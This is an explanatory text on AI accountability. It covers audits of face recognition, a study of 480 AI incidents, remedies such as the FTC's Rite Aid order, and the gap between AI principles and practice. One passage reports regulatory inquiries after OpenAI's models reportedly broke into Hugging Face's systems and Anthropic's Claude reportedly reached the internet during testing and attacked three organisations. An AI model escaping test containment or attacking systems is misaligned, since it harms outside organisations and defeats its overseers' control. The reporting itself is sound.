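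The measure is also narrow because it leaves out any face that a service failed to detect. A company might also have tuned its product to similar photographs. The companies did not have the test photographs, but IBM built a comparable set and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with 17 percent in the retest. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent.

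Face recognition in general was still not fair after gender classification improved. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST examined 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Attempts to reduce bias could also create new problems. For example, IBM built a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

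In June 2020, during protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year and later extended the pause, while Microsoft promised not to sell to the police until there was a federal law. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove gender classification from its face service. The audit had helped draw attention to the issue, and campaigners cited it, but given the protests and new local bans, these changes can't be credited to the audit alone.

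### When audits lead to change

Few audits have had such visible effects. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultants. They use "audit" broadly, so many of these studies are evaluations. They conclude that only some of the audits led to the consequences the auditors wanted, and that academic work in particular often stopped after measuring a problem. Of the abstracts of studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, 32.5 percent mentioned bias and only 14 percent mentioned accountability.

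Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to changes at large technology companies and to the end of an algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. By contrast, the hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope itself. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the FTC. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit.

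Birhane and colleagues argue that audits work better when they name a specific target, ask for a specific response, and involve the people affected. The results also have to reach someone who can act on them, such as a regulator, a court or a campaign with public support. The city can acknowledge and then forget a report that its benefits model "raises fairness concerns" much more easily than a report that it owes 170 named people five months of benefit, especially if those people have a lawyer.

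They also conclude that these conditions can matter more than whether the auditor works inside or outside the company, or whether the audit takes place before or after release. For example, internal auditors may be unable to publish what they find, and a company can easily dismiss outsiders.

These conditions are plausible, but the review is not a proper test of them. Outside academia, Birhane and colleagues looked mainly at prominent organisations, whose successes are easier to find than their failures, and they did not compare otherwise similar audits with and without each condition. The effects of academic work may also take years to appear. An audit can even do harm. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) highlights the warning by Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without changing anything. One simple way to look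 for this is to ask what an organisation changed after its last audit.

### A study of 480 incidents

Another way to study accountability is to start with failures and look for signs of a response. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They removed older incidents and cases such as scams and copyright disputes, leaving 480 from 2020 to 2026. They then searched the reports for keywords and other signs that organisations had followed nine provisions drawn from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from NIST.

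Of 480 AI incidents, 77.1 percent were classed as non-compliant with the AI Act's rule on monitoring a system after its release. Organisations had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 percent of the incidents, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Their own monitoring detected only 24 incidents, and outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered the other 456.

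Under the monitoring rule, 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents (21 of 24) counted as at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3 percent of the others (about 24 of 456). But Mumtaz and colleagues used the way an incident was detected as part of their test for monitoring. An organisation that found its own fault therefore got credit for monitoring partly because it had found the fault, so some of the gap comes from the method. They warn that the internal group is small and probably includes unusually well-run organisations.

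The word "non-compliant" is also misleading. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started yet, and NIST's framework is voluntary, so most of these organisations can't have broken the rules in question. A news report may also not mention a company's monitoring. This matters even more for the finding that 99.6 percent of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, because companies seldom publish these internal studies of privacy risks. The table that explains the coding doesn't include a test for these assessments, and nobody has yet compared the automated coding with the judgement of legal experts.

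The study is useful evidence that outsiders expose most publicly known failures. It can't show how many faults organisations find and fix quietly, and it doesn't separately measure whether the people harmed received redress.

### Who can impose consequences

Courts can order compensation or stop the use of a system. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that Idaho had used an algorithm to calculate for people with developmental disabilities. Birhane and colleagues count this among the clearer successes of outside scrutiny. But a court can act only if someone sues, and a person who doesn't know that an algorithm cut their benefit is unlikely to sue.

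Customers can refuse to renew a contract or withhold payment until the supplier fixes a fault. This works for a large hospital group with several suppliers to choose from, but someone claiming benefits from a city can't switch to another city.

Insurers can exclude a risk or charge more for it. If repairing a model costs $50,000 and the insurer will otherwise raise the yearly premium from $40,000 to $100,000, the repair pays for itself within a year. But insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for part of the harm, so the insurer needs to check that the company made the repair.

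A company's board can stop a release, dismiss an executive or make a bonus depend on resolving audit findings. It can act faster than a court, but it has a financial interest in the product and may never see the audit report unless the auditors answer to it directly.

Regulators can act for people who would never sue, and they can demand evidence that nobody else can see. These powers only help if regulators use them, and New York's consumer agency rarely did under the city's hiring law.

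### The Rite Aid order

The order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, shows how far a regulator's remedies can reach. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers with tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed people, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

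According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, ask its suppliers whether they had tested it, or track false matches afterwards. A later version let staff report a "bad match", but the company did not make sure they did. Rite Aid therefore had no reliable way to learn that the system was failing.

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, so it can't keep a product built on improperly collected data. If it uses a similar biometric system in future, it must tell people when it adds them to the database or acts against them because of a match. It must also investigate their complaints and answer them in writing, and shut the system down if it can't control the risks. The chief executive must certify each year that the company is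 following the order.

These terms deal well with future decisions, but the announcement includes no compensation for people whom staff had already searched or accused. Deleting the images would not clear their names with the police or with neighbours who saw them removed from a shop. The benefits example has the same gap, since a correct model does not fix old cases.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*. The company said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the investigation began.

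### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

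The first major test of these powers may involve incidents the developers have already admitted. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

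*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson on 6 December saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had cited unnamed sources saying that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The legal outcome is uncertain because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

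In the United States, the FTC is investigating whether the same two companies harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices. In October it sent each a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency has sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, which it did not name. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models.

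Readers can easily mistake an inquiry for a verdict, especially when a headline includes the size of a possible fine.

| Case | Stage in early December 2026 | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Commission and the two developers | Information requests; no formal proceedings | The developers admit the incidents; nobody has ruled that they broke the AI Act |
| FTC and the two developers | Demands for documents and testimony | The agency is investigating; it has not proved any harm to consumers |
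| FTC and Rite Aid | Settlement | Rite Aid accepted restrictions but disputed the allegations |
| Commission and X | Decision and fine, under appeal | The Commission found violations of the Digital Services Act; a court may annul the decision |
| Moffatt and Air Canada | Tribunal decision | The airline was liable for what its chatbot told a customer |

If the Commission opens formal proceedings against the two developers this winter, it will still be investigating them. Nobody could properly say that they had broken the Act until the Commission had heard their defence and reached a decision.

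## Checking whether organisations do what their principles say

Most AI principles are voluntary promises, so a regulator will rarely rule on whether a company kept them. Outsiders and internal auditors can still check by turning each principle into observable actions, looking for evidence of each action, and noting what they could not find out. The result is an estimate of the principle-practice gap, the difference between what an organisation's stated principles require and what it does.

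### Turning one sentence into five checks

Suppose a bank's website says, "Our people are accountable for our AI systems, and customers can challenge any decision." Nobody can observe accountability directly, but this statement implies at least five acts that leave evidence. A consumer group looks for that evidence from outside the bank, and the bank's internal auditor later checks the same points with full access.

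| Act | Evidence to look for | Consumer group finds | Internal auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI system has a named owner | Inventory, compared with contracts | Nothing published | 27 of 30 systems have one |
| Owners can stop their systems | Records of shutdowns or drills | Nothing published | Only 2 of 30 could do so without permission |
| Refused customers learn that AI was involved and how to object | Refusal letters | 19 of 20 letters explain both | 480 of 500 letters explain both |
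| Someone who can reverse the decision reviews each objection | Case files | Nothing published | Staff properly reviewed 140 of 150 |
| Someone outside the team questions the owners and can impose consequences | Minutes and resulting actions | Annual report names a risk committee | The committee has never discussed AI |

The consumer group has evidence for two of the five acts, so the bank scores 40 percent if the group counts the rest as failures. The auditor, who requires 90 percent of cases to pass, finds that the bank meets three and gives it 60 percent. They also disagree about which acts the bank performed. Only the auditor counts the named owners and the reviews of objections, because the bank told nobody about them. Only the consumer group counts the committee described in the annual report, because the auditor found that it did nothing about AI.

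The group should therefore record "not done" and "not disclosed" separately. It can write "not done" only when it has evidence that an act did not happen, such as a refusal letter that gives no way to object. It doesn't know whether the bank did what it promised on the other three points, so the bank's score could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, and even the 40 percent depends on the annual report being accurate. The group can narrow this range by asking the bank in writing and publishing the reply. If the bank had promised to publish the names of its owners, not disclosing them would itself be a breach.

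Another reader might derive different acts from the same sentence, so the group should write down its checks and pass marks before it looks at any evidence, and let the bank comment on them. It should also read some of the case files, not just count them. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, warn that measuring compliance only with numbers is likely to make it superficial. For instance, a bank that counts reviewed objections may encourage staff to spend only a minute confirming each refusal.

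### What practitioners report

Researchers who can't see a company's files often ask its staff instead. Some of the earlier results were discouraging. In 2018, McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical cases, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society. Blanchard and colleagues report that the answers of those who had read the code did not differ significantly from those of the rest. Answering a survey is different from making a decision at work, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. But it makes it doubtful that a company changes much by publishing a code and asking people to read it.

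Staff may also accept a principle but disagree about whom it binds. In early 2021, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021). The Australian government's voluntary principles say that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and accountable for its outcomes. Some interviewees thought developers and users were equally responsible for what a system does. Others thought developers could hardly be held responsible for uses they didn't control, especially if the system kept learning after release.

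Much has changed since then, at least in what practitioners say. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies.

| Area | Earlier studies | More recent studies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Staff outside specialist roles also describe them as important | Training: more than 120 papers report too little expertise |
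| Roles and routines | Individual advocates improvised; one team found bias "by happenstance" | Companies employ AI ethics specialists and run regular fairness tests | Support: more than 120 papers report that companies put other AI work first |
| Documentation | Often absent, or unconnected to fairness | More standardised, and part of some people's performance targets | Consistent standards, and clarity about who must keep records up to date |
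| Tools | Many participants had never heard of them | Teams use and adapt them | Fit: more than 100 papers find them too general for daily work |

Teams that lack training can truthfully report that they used a fairness tool, even if they used it poorly or left bias in place. In one of the reviewed studies, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify the model. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the applicant's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information.

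The best evidence for the improvement comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they saw companies taking AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons involve different people at different companies. Practitioners may also have learned what researchers hope to hear. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, but only three observed people at work in detail and two ran controlled experiments.

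The literature is also mainly Western. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with American participants at about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another, but Americans are the largest group either way. Few of the studies cover generative AI, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. If 120 of 161 papers mention a lack of support, that doesn't mean three-quarters of companies fail to provide it, because researchers tend to look for problems.

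A large survey gives a more positive picture, though it has its own weaknesses. In August and September 2024, *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including 307 with experience of developing AI. Of these 307, 88 percent were at least somewhat familiar with accountability as a principle, and 68 percent said they considered ethics principles "often" or "always" in their work. Of the 60 managers, 36 said their company trained employees in AI ethics, and 31 said it regularly audited its AI systems for ethics compliance.

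Those 60 managers were not a random sample, because two-thirds of all participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest from online forums. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share that audits could be anywhere from 39 to 64 percent. It is also unclear what the managers meant by an audit. When asked whether their company carried out ethics-related risk and impact assessments, one developer who answered yes described "peer reviews", and another described security checks on finished software. Neither would be enough for an auditor to judge whether a loan model treats self-employed people fairly.

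### Scoring companies from public evidence

Outsiders can also score what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments from July 2023 onwards. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave credit only for conduct a company had publicly disclosed.

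The average score was just over half of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

A company may score zero here because its security is weak, because it says little about excellent security so as not to help thieves, or because it has few secret models worth stealing. Readers can't tell which from the score, just as the consumer group couldn't tell whether the bank's systems had owners. A high score is also limited as evidence, because it rests largely on the company's own statements. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. The White House accord of 2026 could be scored in the same way, but only if its six signatories publish enough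 information.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check 100 indicators and give a company one point for each that it satisfies, for example by publishing information about its training data, its use of computing power or the effects of its model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

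This index measures how much companies disclose, so a score of 14 shows that a company published very little. It doesn't show that the company's model is unsafe or that its staff test nothing. A company could also earn 95 points by fully describing poor practices. A buyer can use the index to decide which questions to ask, much as they might request test results missing from a model card on Hugging Face.

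### The UK's public register

Public bodies usually have stronger duties to disclose than companies. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, UK public bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The record explains what the tool does, why the organisation uses it and who is responsible for it. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January.

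The register has grown since then, but the number of records still doesn't give a compliance rate, because nobody outside government knows how many tools should be on it. Suppose a department uses 12 tools. Three have too little effect on the public to need a record, and two are exempt on security grounds, which leaves seven that need one. If the department publishes four records, its compliance rate is 57 percent. The public sees only those four records and can't tell how many other tools the department uses.

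The government could fix much of this by requiring each department to publish how many tools it uses, how many it has exempted and why, without naming the sensitive ones. Until then, an outsider can compare the register with contract notices and freedom of information requests, as a reporter did with New York State's inventory. If a department has bought a tool that has no record, that isn't proof of a breach, since the tool may be exempt or not yet in use, but the outsider can ask the department to explain why that specific tool is missing.

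### Five explanations for the gap

Researchers explain the gap between principles and practice in different ways, and one set of interviews can support several explanations. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about AI in their companies. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, eight lacked tools to assess AI, and six described a conflict between fairness and profit. Ten also said they had to rely on blind faith that their suppliers complied with the rules.

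People can't follow a principle that is too vague for them to know what it requires. One participant in a study of AI against human trafficking complained that organisations "just speak words like accountability" without explaining them. The CSIRO interviews are further evidence of this, as are the different ideas of what an assessment is in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* suggests shared platforms where people from different fields can work out what a principle means in a particular setting. But vagueness can't fully explain why organisations fall short. New York's hiring law specifies which ratio to calculate and where to post it, and outsiders still found audits from very few employers.

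The staff who write an organisation's AI principles are rarely the ones who must meet its launch dates. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument that a company is better understood as a collection of groups with different incentives than as a single actor. Deng and colleagues find many reports that leaders resist ethics work when it costs money or delays a product, and that startups have even less capacity for it. But financial incentives can also favour this work. In several of the studies, explainability gained support once customers asked for it.

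**Weak authority.** Staff may know what to do and want to do it, but lack the power. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 54 people working on AI. Of these, 91 percent thought ethical design was very important, but fewer than two-thirds knew whom to approach with a concern, expected anyone to listen, or had enough time to think about the ethics of their product. Only 13 percent thought executives should hold some of the responsibility. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, since leaders who care mainly about the launch date have little reason to let an ethics team delay it.

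Practitioners seem to lack tools that fit their jobs, although there is no general shortage of tools. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 in the OECD's catalogue in July 2025. Many address transparency and fairness, far fewer address explainability or security, and educational tools are the least common type. The 24 schemes that award a mark of trustworthiness concentrate on testing and monitoring finished systems, when a bad choice of data may be hard to undo. In the survey by Morley and colleagues, 28 percent wanted specifications for ethical design, but only 13 percent had used any. Even a suitable tool needs someone with the time to use it. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) finds that the barriers run through whole organisations, while the technical remedies are much narrower.

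**Ethics washing** means using ethical language to gain a good reputation without intending to change anything important. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked for signs of it in OpenAI's public language from 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website (3.8 percent) contained the word "ethics" or a close variant. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. Of 52 research articles the company tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven contained a form of the word "ethics" in the text.

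These counts measure vocabulary. A company can talk about safety and do a great deal for fairness, or talk about ethics and do nothing. OpenAI's wording was unusual, but it scored highest for disclosure in the study of the White House commitments. To show washing, one would need evidence of what the people who wrote the statements knew and intended.

A company can also end up with an empty procedure without anyone intending it. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and compare it with research on American employers after anti-discrimination law was passed. Employers set up offices and procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of workers had not changed. An AI review board that meets every month and never alters a product would fit this pattern, even if its members are sincere.

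Privacy offers a rough test of these explanations. It is about as abstract as fairness, but practitioners know it better and take it more seriously. It was the most familiar principle in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, with 92 percent of the experienced group familiar with it, and it came first in all four studies in the review that compared how practitioners rank principles. The obvious difference is that privacy has had detailed laws and real penalties for years. This suggests that enforcement matters a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because the same laws also made the duty more precise, gave some staff the authority to insist on it, and created a market for privacy tools.

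### Whether there is one gap at all

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, question the metaphor of a gap between principles and practice that needs a bridge. The metaphor has inspired many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks, but the mismatch persists. If the metaphor is misleading, people who accept it may keep building tools when they should be asking how a principle gets its meaning.

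Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, develop a similar view from 14 interviews with people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. Nearly everyone involved in this work has a strong ethical purpose, which makes it a good setting for testing whether commitment is enough. The interviewees still disagreed about what responsible conduct required.

Privacy was one point of disagreement. The developer of a chatbot for people who may be victims assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect internet addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. A participant who searches the dark web for traffickers took privacy seriously as a duty to protect data already in hand, but would use almost any data that might expose exploitation. Both could sign a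 principle such as "respect privacy", but the principle doesn't specify whose reading is right, so an auditor would have to decide that before scoring them.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points where an ethical concern can be lost. First, people may not notice it. An investigator who linked visa, travel and financial records was asked about racial profiling and replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Second, people may notice the concern but give it less weight than something else, such as revenue. Third, they may want to act but lack the money or authority, like the researcher who wanted to spend time with a tool's future users but had no funding for it. Fourth, they may build a safeguard that never reaches the public, or that disappears when the staff who maintained it leave.

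They conclude that each loss needs its own remedy. Ethics training won't help a researcher who has no budget, and funding won't persuade an investigator that profiling is a problem. They also want teams to record what they decided not to collect or infer, because an auditor can't see those choices in the finished system. One team, for example, left workers' photographs out of its screening tool because they carried "too much risk of harm", although frontline staff had supported including them.

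This describes how the work happens better than the idea that a principle is finished before anyone carries it out. The evidence is limited because the study relies on what 14 people said about their own decisions, and it includes no survivors or workers whom the systems affect. A defender of the older term could also reply that the four points are just places where a gap opens.

The disagreement matters less for a specific promise than for a broad one. If a bank says customers can object to a decision and then ignores their objections, it has broken its promise, however complicated the reasons. For a principle such as "respect privacy", the critics are right that a checklist can hide a dispute about meaning. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* accepts that an organisation must narrow a principle to act on it, and proposes a useful test: whether the organisation can reverse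 its choice and whether it responds to complaints from outsiders.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

A gap between an organisation's principles and its practice looks much the same from outside whatever its cause. To find the cause, a researcher needs evidence that only one explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
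|---|---|---|
| Vague principles | Teams read the same principle differently, and conduct improves when someone defines it | Teams agree on what it requires and still don't do it |
| Conflicting incentives | Teams do the cheap checks and skip those that delay a launch | Teams skip cheap and costly checks equally often |
| Weak authority | Records show that staff found a fault, asked for a fix and were overruled | Staff with the power to stop a release never use it, even for serious faults |
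| Poor tools | Teams with time and authority try to run a test and fail | Teams have a suitable tool and leave it unused |
| Ethics washing | Internal messages show that leaders knew a public claim was false or never meant to act on it | Leaders accept large costs to keep a promise that nobody outside can see |
| Different judgements in different settings | Committed teams record good reasons for opposite choices | Teams agree once they have the same money and authority |

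A company could test several of these directly. Suppose it has 80 product teams that are all supposed to check their systems for unfair errors before release. It divides them at random into four groups of 20 and changes one thing for each group except the first.

| What the group receives | Teams that complete the check |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8 of 20 |
| An exact definition of an unfair error | 9 of 20 |
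| A tool made for their product, with training | 10 of 20 |
| A reviewer who can delay the release | 17 of 20 |

Chance could easily produce the small differences between the first three groups, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 17 and 8. In this company, weak authority was probably the main obstacle. The researcher should also look at the quality of the checks, since a team that fears a delay may just fill in the form. The three changes might work better together, because a reviewer with a vague standard may approve anything.

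Evidence of this kind seems scarce, since only two of 161 studies were controlled experiments. Researchers can sometimes study the effects of events instead. For example, if a company gives its safety team a veto and changes nothing else, they can compare its releases before and after. Deng and colleagues report that many companies create policies and specialist roles when they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it. Researchers could therefore study how companies respond when a law is delayed, as the EU has done with the high-risk duties of its AI Act. If companies cut their ethics staff soon after the announcement, expected penalties were probably a major reason for employing them. If they keep them, habit, customers or conviction may matter more.

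Ethics washing is the hardest explanation to test, since a company that practised it would be unlikely to give researchers access. A company that keeps the promises outsiders can see and neglects the rest looks suspicious, but ordinary pressure from customers would produce the same pattern. Proof of intent usually requires internal documents, a whistleblower or legally compelled testimony. Two officials were found to have intentionally misled others about Robodebt by an anti-corruption commission, which had powers that researchers who run surveys or compile transparency indexes don't have.
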